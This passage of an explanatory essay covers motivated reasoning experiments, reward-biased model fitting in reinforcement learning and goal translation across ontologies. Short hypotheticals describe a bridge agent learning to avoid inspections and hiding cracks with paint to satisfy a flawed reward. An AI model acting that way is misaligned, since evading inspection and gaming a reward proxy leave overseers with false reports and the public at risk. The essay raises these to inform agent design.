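The method can't separate how much someone wants a conclusion from how easily her wishes sway her, because only the product of the two, φM, affects her answer. Thaler found a larger gap among strong partisans, but either factor could explain it.

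### Stopping early at pleasant conclusions

Outside experiments like Thaler's, people often decide for themselves when they have seen enough evidence. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) studied this with a game in which 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt in a television or telephone factory. Each factory's own product made up 60 per cent of the items. Participants had to say which factory they were in, and could answer whenever they liked. Each had "invested" in one type of factory, winning points for being in it and losing points for being in the other, whatever they answered. They earned separate points for correct answers, so wishful answers could only cost them money.

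Participants stopped sooner when they concluded they were in the factory they had invested in. They also mistook 31 per cent of the unpleasant factories for pleasant ones, but only 25 per cent of the pleasant factories for unpleasant ones. A second study with 92 people showed the same pattern.

To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted drift-diffusion models, in which a running total of evidence moves noisily between two boundaries until it hits one and triggers that answer. A wish could move the starting point towards the boundary for the pleasant answer, or change the drift, the average speed at which the total moves. They compared the models using a score that penalises complexity, where lower is better.

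| What the wish affects | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28,695 |
| Starting point | 28,534 |
| Drift | 28,521 |
| Both | 28,459 |

In the best model, the starting point was 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, and the drift was faster in pleasant factories. The model with both biases was also slightly better than the model with neither at predicting answers it hadn't been fitted to.

A biased drift keeps distorting beliefs as evidence comes in, unlike a biased starting point, whose effect shrinks. Each item in the game should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who used a factor of more than 1.84 for each pleasant item, and the correct factor for each unpleasant one, would become surer that she was in a pleasant factory the longer she watched an unpleasant one. With a smaller bias, she would still reach the right answer, but more slowly.

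Early stopping looks like another way to talk oneself into something. But a reasoner who updates correctly can't use it to raise her average belief. Before she makes an observation, the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals the belief she holds now:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

Here H is the claim, and the sum runs over every possible observation *e*. This holds at each step, so it holds whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop.

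Suppose she starts at 0.5 and plans to continue until she reaches 0.9, and let *q* be the chance that she ever does. Her belief can't fall below 0 when she fails, so her average belief is at least 0.9*q*. That average must be 0.5, so *q* is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. If the claim is true, which has probability 0.5, enough good evidence will eventually take her to 0.9. This leaves a probability of at most 0.056 that the claim is false and she still reaches 0.9. Since the claim is false half the time, she can persuade herself of a false claim at most one time in nine.

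With a lower threshold she can reach pleasant conclusions more often, but she will hold them less firmly. Suppose she stops when her probability that the bridge is sound reaches either 0.6 or 0.1, and the evidence comes in small enough pieces for her to stop exactly there. She will stop at 0.6 80 per cent of the time, because her average final probability must equal the 0.5 she started with (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5). Of those pleasant conclusions, 40 per cent will be wrong, but her belief isn't biased, since she is only 60 per cent confident in them. If she later remembers "the bridge is sound" and forgets the 60 per cent, she will be overconfident. An auditor should therefore ask an agent how confident it was when it stopped looking, as well as what it concluded.

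The factory game recorded people's answers but not their confidence. The error rates imply that about 71 per cent of the pleasant answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of the unpleasant ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A correct reasoner who stopped slightly sooner at pleasant answers could have produced the same figures. The shifted starting point isn't clear evidence of a biased belief either, because it has the same effect as moving the pleasant boundary closer. It could be a bias only in how people respond. *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons* (Wühr, Fasold and Memmert, 2020) reports a bias of this kind among rival football fans.

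The case that wishes affected how people weighed the evidence depends mainly on the drift, because a stopping rule determines how far the total has to move but not how fast it moves. Gesiarz and colleagues take the change in drift to mean that people gave pleasant items more weight. But a steady pull towards the pleasant answer, regardless of the items, would change the drift in the same way.

### How a preference can flip the choice of model

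In the factory game, a television was always evidence for a television factory. Often, though, the same observation supports opposite conclusions under different models, and Qiao's experiment tests how a preference affects beliefs in that case. The 193 participants, all students, saw two carts, A and B, each holding an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls. The computer chose X or Y by rolling a die, chose a cart by tossing a coin, and drew a ball from that urn. The students saw the ball's colour and gave the probability that it came from an urn marked X. The cart represents the model because it determines which urn a purple ball is evidence for.

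Each student played two blocks of 27 rounds. In one block they earned 5 tokens whichever urn the computer had chosen, and in the other they earned 25 tokens if it had chosen X and 5 if it had chosen Y. Both blocks used the same set of problems and offered the same additional prize for accuracy. If students saw the same evidence but consistently gave X a higher probability when it paid more, the likely reason was that they wanted the urn to be X.

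In one of the problems, X and Y were equally likely before the draw. In cart A, 70 per cent of the balls in X and 25 per cent of those in Y were purple. In cart B, the figures were 35 and 85 per cent. If a purple ball is drawn, the probability of X is 0.74 if the ball came from cart A and 0.29 if it came from cart B. Cart B fits the observation better, because it produces a purple ball 60 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for cart A. The correct answer is the average of 0.74 and 0.29, weighted by how well each cart fits, which is 0.49. Someone who picks the cart that fits best and ignores the other will answer 0.29.

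Now suppose that a preference for X makes a student multiply the probability of a purple ball from X by *t*, whichever cart she is considering. Cart A will seem to fit better than cart B when

0.5 × (0.70t + 0.25) > 0.5 × (0.35t + 0.85)

which is true when *t* is above 1.71. The table gives the probability of X that two kinds of student would report.

| Bias towards X (t) | Averages the carts | Picks the cart that seems to fit best |
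|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.49 | 0.29, using cart B |
| 1.70 | 0.62 | 0.41, using cart B |
| 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.83, using cart A |

Between the last two rows the bias hardly changes, but the student who picks one cart switches to the other and her answer doubles. The more equally the carts fit, the less bias it takes to make her switch. If 65 per cent of the balls in cart B's urn Y were purple instead of 85 per cent, the threshold for switching would fall to 1.14. A bias of 1.2, about the size of the one in Thaler's experiment, would then move her answer from 0.35 to 0.77, while the answer of a student who averages would move only from 0.54 to 0.58. The student who picks one cart would also have the kind of justification Kunda describes, because she chose the explanation that seemed to fit the evidence best.

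Qiao used the answers from the equal-pay block to sort the students by how they reasoned. Of the 193, 132 seemed to average the carts, 33 seemed to pick the best-fitting one, and 28 mostly stayed at the prior. Paying more for X raised its reported probability by 1.7 percentage points overall. The rise was 8.4 points among students who picked one cart and 0.5 points among those who averaged, which isn't statistically different from zero. These sizes depend on the sorting method. When Qiao let the size of errors vary by type of student, the model put 63 students in the group that picked one cart, and the effects fell to 4.9 and 0.1 points, though the difference between the groups remained significant.

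If switching between carts explains the larger effect, the effect should be greatest in problems where a weak bias is enough to cause a switch. Qiao predicted this, but the estimates had the predicted sign without being statistically significant. The test was weak, with only 33 of the relevant students and seven problems in which they could switch to a more favourable cart. The students also never said which cart they thought the ball had come from, so there is no direct evidence that anyone switched.

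Some of the answers do look like switches. In the problem described above, seven students gave answers close to the best-fit prediction when the pay was equal, and six of them jumped to roughly what the other cart implied when X paid more. This also helps to answer a worry about the 8.4 points. In most of the problems the best-fitting cart is the one less favourable to X, so Qiao's procedure tends to select students who gave X low probabilities in the equal-pay block. Any who did so partly by chance would give higher probabilities in the other block, even without a preference. But chance alone would probably have moved them towards the average of the two carts' predictions, and none of the seven ended up there.

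It is less clear that a small bias caused this. The lowest switching threshold in any of Qiao's problems is 1.5, and a bias that strong would shift an averaging student from 50 to 60 per cent. The averaging students shifted by half a point. So the students who picked one cart were probably more biased to begin with, or something besides the modelled switch moved them. The arithmetic still gives a designer a reason to have an agent average over its models, since a slight bias then has only a slight effect. The experiment supports that advice less strongly, because the two groups may have differed in other ways besides how they used the carts.

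### Good news, bad news and null results

A simpler prediction is that people should change their minds more after good news than after bad news. The usual experiment gives people imperfect feedback, such as on how they did on an intelligence test, and compares their updates with Bayes' rule. Thaler's review of this work finds mixed results. Möbius and colleagues, Eil and Rao, and Charness and Dave found stronger updating after good news. Ertac, Kuhnen, Coutts, Barron, and Buser and colleagues did not, and according to Qiao some experiments found stronger responses to bad news. Barron's participants had money at stake, much like Qiao's, and on average they updated approximately as Bayes' rule requires. Both facts make the result especially relevant to designers.

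One reason for the disagreement may be that people underreact to nearly all evidence in such experiments, which makes a small difference between good and bad news hard to detect. Thaler's messages avoid this problem because people should not react to them at all. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same method with more than 1,500 people to test news that is pleasant but has nothing to do with the person who hears it, such as a higher survival rate for children with leukaemia or lower infant mortality.

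| Kind of welcome message | Extra trust, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| News that suits one's party | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| News that one did better than expected | 8.5 | 2.7 |

This null result is much more informative than most because it makes an average effect of more than about 1.2 points unlikely. Optimists and pessimists also don't seem to have cancelled each other out in the average, since people whose first guesses were hopeful trusted good news no more than people with gloomy first guesses did.

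Kunda's account implies that the bias should be stronger when the evidence is vague, since vague evidence makes a wanted conclusion easier to justify. The studies Qiao reviews also have conflicting results on this. Mayraz found that people's beliefs shifted more towards profitable outcomes when they were less certain. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous, but only when people stood to lose, not gain. But Hu and Papadokonstantaki found that people favoured good news about themselves most when they knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous.

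Bias may also depend on how soon people expect to learn the truth. In an experiment by Drobner, people updated too optimistically when they didn't expect to learn it soon, and without bias when they did. If this holds more widely, a reasoner who expects a prompt check is less likely to flatter herself. On the present evidence, it is reasonable to expect some bias in beliefs about politics and about oneself, and to be suspicious of claims about a general preference for good news.

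### Why wanting something might change a belief

One proposed cause is that some beliefs are pleasant to hold. Gesiarz and colleagues suggest that a false belief may benefit someone if the pleasure of holding it outweighs the money lost through the mistake. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker built a similar formal theory, in which people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, and the best belief balances this enjoyment against the harm that optimism does to their decisions. Thaler's null result suggests that pleasantness alone isn't enough. Most people in a follow-up survey expected the good news about the world to make others happier, yet it didn't make participants any more trusting.

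A second proposal is that people deceive themselves to persuade others. Someone who sincerely believes in her party or her own talent can argue for it more convincingly, and Thaler thinks such motives explain the results better than pleasure does. Researchers have found this kind of self-persuasion at international debating competitions. But the proposal doesn't easily explain the results from Qiao's urns and the factory game, where participants had nobody to persuade and nothing to prove about themselves. Hutmacher and colleagues suspect that motivated reasoning depends mainly on how much a belief matters to a person's identity, though they note that similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity.

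Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that motivated reasoning arises when the process that trains actions also partly trains perception. This explanation requires neither pleasure in the belief itself nor an audience. Brains learn which actions to repeat from whether things turn out better or worse than expected. If the same process trained the visual cortex, the unpleasantness of seeing a lion would teach it not to recognise lions, and the person would be eaten. Perception therefore has to learn in some other way. But many activities are partly perception and partly action. Someone who suspects that she is behind on her taxes has to open her accounts to find out, which makes her feel worse each time. Alexander speculates that if even 5 per cent of the process responds to reward, that could teach her not to look, though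 it would not convince her that she has paid.

The researcher Steven Byrnes applies the idea to thinking in general. On his view, people plan by searching for thoughts that seem good rather than bad. This works well most of the time, but it also leads them to avoid unpleasant possibilities by not thinking about them. Motivated reasoning would then be a side effect of planning, and evolution wouldn't need to have favoured it for its own sake. Anxiety may partly counteract it by making some unpleasant thoughts hard to put aside.

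This proposal would explain why people recall convenient facts, as Kunda describes, and why they stop looking once the news is good. It could also explain Drobner's result, since a prompt check would punish a comfortable mistake soon enough for the person to learn from it. But Alexander and Byrnes don't test the proposal, and it doesn't obviously predict that good news about strangers should have no effect. Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers still don't know whether biases in simple reward learning share a mechanism with motivated reasoning about topics such as politics.

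Of the three proposals, reward learning would apply most directly to an artificial agent, including a language model that reasons in text before it answers. The agent would need only a reward that trains how it chooses what to consider next, not feelings or a reputation. Suppose an agent responsible for bridges loses reward on the day an inspection finds a crack, while the penalty for a collapse comes years later. Training could teach it to avoid inspections long before any bridge collapsed.

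## Choosing how much reward may bias model learning

An agent that learns to avoid inspections stops finding out what they would show. Something similar can happen to an agent that weighs its evidence without bias. If it fits its world model to its data as closely as possible and always does what looks best according to that model, a few unlucky results can make it abandon a good option permanently. Reward plays no part in the fitting, but it affects which data the agent collects. One remedy is to deliberately bias the model towards high reward. Psychologists look for this kind of preference-driven bias in optimistic people, and it can help or harm depending on what the agent observes later.

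### Why fitting the data isn't neutral

The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. In practice, the agent adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each model gives the observed data and chooses the model with the highest total, called the log-likelihood. It then acts as if that model were true, which control engineers call certainty equivalence.

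*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces what engineers learned about it. In 1974 Mandl proved that the estimates converge to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. Every action then helps the agent tell the models apart. But few interesting problems meet this condition. For example, two models of a pair of slot machines can make the same predictions for one machine and different predictions for the other. An agent that plays only the first machine will never learn which model is right.

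In 1979 Borkar and Varaiya showed that, in general, the estimate settles on a model that correctly predicts the results of the agent's own policy. This property is called closed-loop identification. The loop is closed because the model determines the actions and the actions determine the data. The model may still be wrong about actions the agent has stopped taking.

These leftover errors all lean the same way. Let M be the real world, M̂ the model the agent settles on, and π̂ the policy that is best according to M̂. If J(π, M) is the average reward that a policy earns in a world, and J*(M) is the most that any policy can earn there, then

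J*(M̂) = J(π̂, M̂) = J(π̂, M) ≤ J*(M)

The first step holds because π̂ is the best policy for M̂, and the second because the model correctly predicts what π̂ does. The last holds because some other policy may do better in the real world. So the model can underestimate the best achievable reward but never overestimate it. An agent tries the options it overrates and gets less reward than it expected, but it avoids the options it underrates and so doesn't correct its mistake.

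Suppose the bridge agent tests a new sealant three times during an unusually harsh winter, and it fails each time. The agent goes back to welded repairs and learns to predict their results perfectly. An auditor who compares its predictions with what happens next will find no errors, because the agent never again tests its belief about the sealant.

### Kumar and Becker's remedy

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, proposed a bias in the opposite direction. Their method, now known as reward-biased maximum likelihood, chooses the model that maximises

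log-likelihood of M after t steps + w(t) × J*(M)

where w(t) is a weight that the designer sets. (The method also works with any increasing function of J*.) The agent then follows the best policy for the chosen model. Between two models that fit about equally well, it acts on the one in which it could earn more.

The weight has to satisfy two conditions:

w(t) → ∞ and w(t)/t → 0

The log-likelihood is a sum over steps, so evidence about anything the agent keeps doing grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, t. If the weight on reward grows more slowly than t, this evidence will eventually outweigh it, and the model will stay accurate about the agent's own policy. Evidence about an abandoned option stops growing, so a weight that increases without limit will eventually outweigh it and lead the agent to try that option again.

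With both conditions in place, Kumar and Becker could show that J*(M̂) settles at a value at least as high as J*(M). By the earlier argument, it can't be higher, because the model correctly predicts what its own policy earns. The two are therefore equal, and in the long run the agent earns as much on average as if it had known the true model from the start.

### A bandit with one doubtful arm

The slot machine problem is an example of what researchers call a bandit problem, and each machine is called an arm. Arm A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5, and arm B has paid 4 times in 10. If θ is B's unknown probability of paying, the log-likelihood is 4 log θ + 6 log(1 − θ). Plain fitting picks the θ that makes this highest, which is 0.4, so the agent abandons B. That could easily be a mistake, since an arm that pays 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of paying four times or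 fewer in ten.

Now add 10 times the best available payoff:

4 log θ + 6 log(1 − θ) + 10 × max(0.5, θ)

If B is worse than A, the best available payoff is 0.5 whatever θ is, so the best candidate below 0.5 is still 0.4, with a total of −1.73. The best candidate above 0.5 is 0.63, with a total of −1.51. The agent adopts 0.63 because it has the higher total, and so tries B.

| B's record | Plain estimate | Estimate with a weight of 10 | Smallest weight that gets B another try |
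|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 8.1 |
| 4 in 11 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 12.3 |
| 40 in 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 81 |

If B fails on the next try, the estimate falls back to 0.36 and the agent returns to A. After 40 payments in 100 tries, the same weight changes neither the estimate nor the choice. The estimate jumps because the method commits to one model at a time, as some students did with the carts in Qiao's experiment. Here the jump is useful because it leads the agent to try B.

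The example also shows why the weight must grow, but not too fast. If the weight stayed at 10, the agent would give up on B for good after 4 payouts in 11 tries, even if B's true payout rate were 60 per cent. If the weight equalled the number of tries, it would be 100 after B had paid 40 times in 100. The estimate would still be 0.63, and the agent would keep playing a bad arm for ever. A weight of 4 log t avoids both problems. If B keeps paying 40 per cent of the time, the agent tries it about 34 times in its first 1,000 plays and about 68 times in its first million.

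Theory also supports logarithmic weights. Kumar and Becker's guarantee concerns only the long-run average, which an agent could reach after an enormous number of wasted plays. A stricter measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, proved that a weight proportional to log t keeps regret from growing faster than log t, provided the constant multiplying log t in the weight is large enough. The required constant depends on the gap between the two best arms, which the agent usually doesn't know. They showed that, for some kinds of reward, the agent can estimate this gap as it plays.

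Other weights suit other problems. In *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs*, Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used a weight of the square root of t for environments with many states, and proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. In *Maximize to Explore*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) set one weight in advance for all episodes and obtained a similar bound. This is consistent with Kumar and Becker, whose conditions are for a run that never ends. A designer who knows the run's length can choose a single weight to suit it.

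### What the agent has to find out afterwards

The bias helps only if the agent learns how often B pays. If the agent must commit to 1,000 plays before seeing any more results, its estimate stays at 0.63 and it plays B every time. If B actually pays 40 per cent of the time, the agent collects about 400 instead of the 500 it would have got from A. If it had seen the result of each play, it would have switched back to A after one failure at the start.

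The agent must also survive the experiment. Mete, Singh and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for environments with many states, but they assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite time on average, whatever policy it follows. In such an environment, mistakes reduce reward but never make a state permanently unreachable. An agent that tries an optimistic idea on a bridge in use may not be able to try again if the idea fails.

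Even prompt and harmless results won't help if they measure the wrong thing. If the bridge agent is rewarded for bridges without visible cracks, it may be optimistic about a thick paint that covers them. When it tries the paint, the cracks disappear from view and the data confirm its estimate. Reward bias corrects a model that underestimates the agent's reward, but it can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing, and it may lead the agent to such a loophole sooner.

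### Optimistic World Models

Until recently, researchers had used reward-biased likelihood mostly on small problems, because it is hard to search all possible models for the one with the best total. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Optimistic World Models* (2026). Their main test case was DreamerV3, which fits a world model to recorded experience and then trains its policy entirely on sequences the model generates. They point out that this method is also certainty equivalence and has the same risk of settling on a pessimistic model.

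Their addition to the model's training loss is

L = −α Σ A × log p(s′ | s, a) − η Σ H

Both sums run over imagined steps. p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gave to the next state it imagined, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the imagined future turned out than the agent's value function predicted. Lowering the first part of the loss makes the model give more probability to outcomes that were better than predicted and less to those that were worse. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how spread out the prediction is. The second part of the loss discourages the model from becoming too certain.

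Reinforcement learning commonly uses the same rule to train actions. Mete and colleagues apply it to events in the world. Scott Alexander suspects that reward partly trains human perception in a similar way, but Mete and colleagues do this on purpose and with a very small weight (α = 0.0001).

The agents played Atari100K, a set of 26 video games, with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 averaged 152.68, compared with 97.45 for the original. The optimistic version did better in 14 games and worse in 11, and both versions scored zero in Freeway.

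| Game | Original, mean | Optimistic, mean | Original, median | Optimistic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | 16,816 | 8,955 | 7,215 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 | 91,717 | 14,185 | 51,325 |
| Private Eye | 894 | 1,676 | 100 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | 2,640 | 2,140 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| Qbert | 1,358 | 1,138 | 1,263 | 788 |

Krull and Up N Down account for about 54 of the 55 points by which the average rose, and the other 24 games together added less than 2. The improvement in Up N Down looks solid, since the median of the ten training runs rose too. In Krull the median fell, so a few runs with very high scores must have raised the mean. When the researchers made the same change to STORM, another agent with a world model, its average rose only from 75.90 to 80.68, although it scored a little in Freeway, where the original STORM scored nothing.

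The results on simulated machines fit the theory better. Optimism ought to help most when rewards are rare, because an agent that has never seen a reward has little reason to look for one. On a task in which a two-part pendulum earns reward only when it is nearly upright, the mean score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 when the agent received the exact physical state, and from 14.2 to 38.6 when it received images. These scores are still low, as the maximum is 1,000. On a task in which a cart had to swing up a pole for a similarly rare reward, the score rose from 664 to 747 with the physical state and from 752 to 796 with images. On most of the other tasks, the two versions performed about equally well.

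Optimism may not account for all of the improvement, because removing the entropy part of the loss made the agents perform worse, and that part doesn't favour good outcomes. The scores also measure how well the agents played, not how much the bias distorted their models.

That distortion may be permanent. Mete and colleagues use the average log-likelihood per step where Kumar and Becker used the total. Dividing by t turns the conditions on the weight into α(t) → 0 and t × α(t) → ∞. If α is constant, the data never completely outweigh the payoff term. For example, a model might have to learn the probability of an event that happens 10 per cent of the time and is worth 10, when the alternative is worth 1. With unlimited data and a constant weight of 0.1 on the average payoff, the highest-scoring model puts the probability at 0.28. With a weight of 0.0001, the highest-scoring model puts it at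 0.1001.

The numbers don't apply directly to DreamerV3, which rescales its advantages, but agents with an α of 0.1 performed badly in the tests. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant weight is probably too simple and suggest one that adapts to the agent's experience. Until then, a weight as small as theirs may do little damage.

### Optimistic dynamics and a corrected reward

Another reason to let reward into model learning is that accuracy and usefulness can come apart. An agent may seek out the few situations in which a generally accurate model is wrong, because mistakes in its favour look like opportunities. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, therefore train the model and the policy on the same objective. The model that maximises this objective gives each possible sequence of events τ the probability

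q(τ) = p(τ) × R(τ) / Σ p(τ′) × R(τ′)

where p is the true probability, R is the return (the total reward of the sequence), and the sum covers all possible sequences. If a policy earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, the products are 1 and 0.9. Dividing each by their sum, 1.9, gives probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47.

An agent that took this model at its word would expect a return of 5.74, three times the true average of 1.9. Eysenbach and colleagues prevent this by changing the reward as well. For a whole sequence, the corrected return is

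log R(τ) + log( p(τ) / q(τ) )

The second term penalizes any sequence that the model makes more likely than it really is. With this correction, the return of 10 gives log(10 × 0.1/0.526) and the return of 1 gives log(1 × 0.9/0.474), both of which are log 1.9. The agent arrives at the right value for its policy even though it imagines the good outcome more than half the time.

| Model's probability for the return of 10 | Average return in the model | Estimate from the corrected return |
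|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the truth) | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| 0.53 | 5.74 | 1.90 |
| 0.90 | 9.10 | 1.37 |

The last column converts the average corrected return back from a logarithm. Whatever probabilities the model uses, this estimate can't exceed the true average. The accurate model's estimate is too low because the logarithm shrinks large returns, and the right amount of optimism in the model corrects this exactly. In their algorithm, Eysenbach and colleagues apply a similar correction at every step. They prove that the corrected estimate also never overstates the true value, though it may understate it.

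The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it estimates the ratio p/q by training a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The classifier's confidence indicates how much more likely a transition is in the real environment than in the agent's model. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as possible.

In one experiment, the agent's model of a small grid was too coarse to show exactly where the obstacles were. Without the correction, the agent tried to walk through a wall. With it, the agent avoided areas where the classifier detected errors in the model, and it reached the goal.

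But when Eysenbach and colleagues moved on to simulated robots, the correction made performance worse. It penalises the agent for going where its model is wrong, which is often where the agent has most to learn. They dropped the correction from the policy's reward and kept the optimistic model, so the version that worked on robots has no guarantee against overestimates. That version performed about as well as a standard method on three walking and running tasks and better on four tasks with a robotic hand. Some of the model's predictions were physically impossible, such as a puck sliding towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it.

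In another grid experiment, agents reused the optimistic model for new tasks. It sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original one and did not slow learning on dissimilar ones. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who expects such a model to be useless for other goals, but a small grid is an easy test.

### Optimism about luck

The same kind of bias can appear without anyone intending it. Control as inference turns planning into a question about probabilities, which researchers can answer with standard statistical methods. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the approach by adding to each step an imaginary observation that the step was "optimal". The probability of this observation rises exponentially with the step's reward. The agent assumes that every step was optimal and works out which actions it probably took.

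If each action has only one possible result, this works well. If results are random, the calculation also revises the probabilities of the results. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. With no immediate reward and the same two outcomes, worth 10 and 1, this formula gives log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e), or 7.70. An agent that used it would turn down a certain 7 for a gamble worth 1.9 on average. It would also put the probability of the good outcome at 0.999.

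That probability is a valid estimate of what happened, given that things went well, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast. For example, lottery winners held winning tickets, but that doesn't make a new ticket likely to win. Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for each departure from the true dynamics.

The size of the error depends on the scale of the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula with a temperature τ, which divides the values before the exponential and multiplies the logarithm afterwards. With τ at 10, the gamble is worth 2.36 instead of 7.70. A designer could therefore make the agent far more reckless by changing only the units of reward.

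Levine's solution is to keep the dynamics fixed, so that the calculation can change the probabilities of actions but not the probabilities of their results. The value then uses the ordinary average of V(s′), which returns the gamble's value to 1.9. An approximation that omits this restriction can reintroduce the problem. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes one in which the inferred dynamics are again biased towards high-value states.

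Kumar and Becker's agent is optimistic about what it doesn't know, so each new result leaves less room for optimism. An agent that uses exact inference in a random world is instead optimistic about how random events will turn out. Even if it knows from a million trials that the good outcome has a probability of 0.1, it will plan as though that outcome were almost certain. More data can't correct this, because the bias enters after the agent has fitted its model.

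Eysenbach and colleagues show how this can reduce reward in a test with three states. Going right leads to a slightly higher reward than going left, but half the time the wind blows the agent away from that higher reward. VMBPO, an earlier method that trains its model and policy on exponentials of the return, went right and earned less. Their method, with its correction in place, went left.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

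Some agents have to learn from recorded data and can't collect more. For example, a hospital might want a treatment policy based on past patients, without letting the agent experiment on new ones. Plain fitting is still not neutral here, but the error is now in the opposite direction, toward overestimates. An agent that picks the option that looks best will tend to pick one it overrates, and it gets no new data to correct the overestimate.

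Suppose there are 20 new arms besides A, each with 10 recorded tries and a true payout rate of 40 per cent. The chance that a given arm has paid six times or more is 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one of the 20 has done so is 97 per cent. The agent will almost certainly find an arm that looks better than A, play it from then on, and lose 0.1 per play.

The remedy is to reverse the sign of the bias. To judge an arm that has paid 6 times in 10, a pessimistic agent could subtract 10 times the arm's payoff from the log-likelihood:

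6 log θ + 4 log(1 − θ) − 10θ

This is highest at 0.37, so the agent stays with A. If the arm has paid 60 times in 100, the estimate is 0.58 and the agent switches. With 10 tries, an arm needs 8 payments to beat A, and there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 bad arms has that many. The same protection can make the agent miss a good arm. One that really pays 60 per cent of the time has about an 83 per cent chance of paying fewer than 8 times in 10.

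Methods for learning from fixed data usually apply their pessimism to the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues cite MOReL, MOPO and COMBO, which lower the reward wherever the model seems inaccurate, and note that such penalties have proved critical to good performance on this kind of data. Their own correction is a similar penalty, but it held back robots that could collect new data. A designer therefore needs to know whether the agent will be able to test its guesses before choosing between an optimistic and a pessimistic bias.

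Many agents will learn first from recordings and later from their own actions. For these agents, the weight should change sign only once they can safely try things and see the results. Until then, a bridge-maintenance agent trained on old records should be pessimistic about a sealant that appears in only three of them. Once engineers give it a disused bridge to practise on, it can be somewhat optimistic there while staying pessimistic about bridges that carry traffic.

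The biased estimate is unsuitable for reports, whichever sign the designer chooses for the weight. An engineer who asks how rewarding arm B is needs the estimate of 0.40 from 10 tries, even if the agent is acting on 0.63. The agent can provide this by fitting a second model to the same data with the weight at zero and using it for reports and safety checks. An auditor can also use the gap between the two estimates to see how much the value term contributes to the one the agent acts on.

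## Carrying a goal through a change of ontology

Fitting a second model without the reward term shows how far reward has shifted an agent's estimates, but only if both models describe the world in the same terms. An agent that replaces its ontology may lose the terms that defined its goal. De Blanc, who called this an ontological crisis, imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, in which case the agent can't work out how good any state is. People can go through something similar. *Ontological Crisis*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that the goals that came with that faith no longer make sense.

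Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the goal of making diamonds to distinguish two difficulties. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since carbon atoms contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks might contain something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to identify diamonds in the agent's model. Some agents already revise their ontology while they work. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one built for a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Its world model includes a written account of the game's objects, types and relations, alongside a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses.

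### Translating a goal by the structure of two models

A designer could try to avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world itself, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise causal models, treats utility as a special variable and suggests that an agent can always observe it. This assumption fits a person who can tell that she is better off even when she has misunderstood why. But an agent that looks after patients cannot directly observe whether they have recovered, so someone still has to connect the utility variable to the world.

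De Blanc's own method translates the goal from an old model, for which the designers have defined a utility function, to a new model that the agent now thinks is more accurate. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The two models can be compared because they have the same actions and sensors.

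The translation is a stochastic map, φ, which turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(k | s) × U_old(k)

where the sum runs over the old states *k*. To find a good φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, the agent uses φ to translate it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and uses ψ to translate the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should expect the same sensor readings. De Blanc therefore picks the maps that minimise

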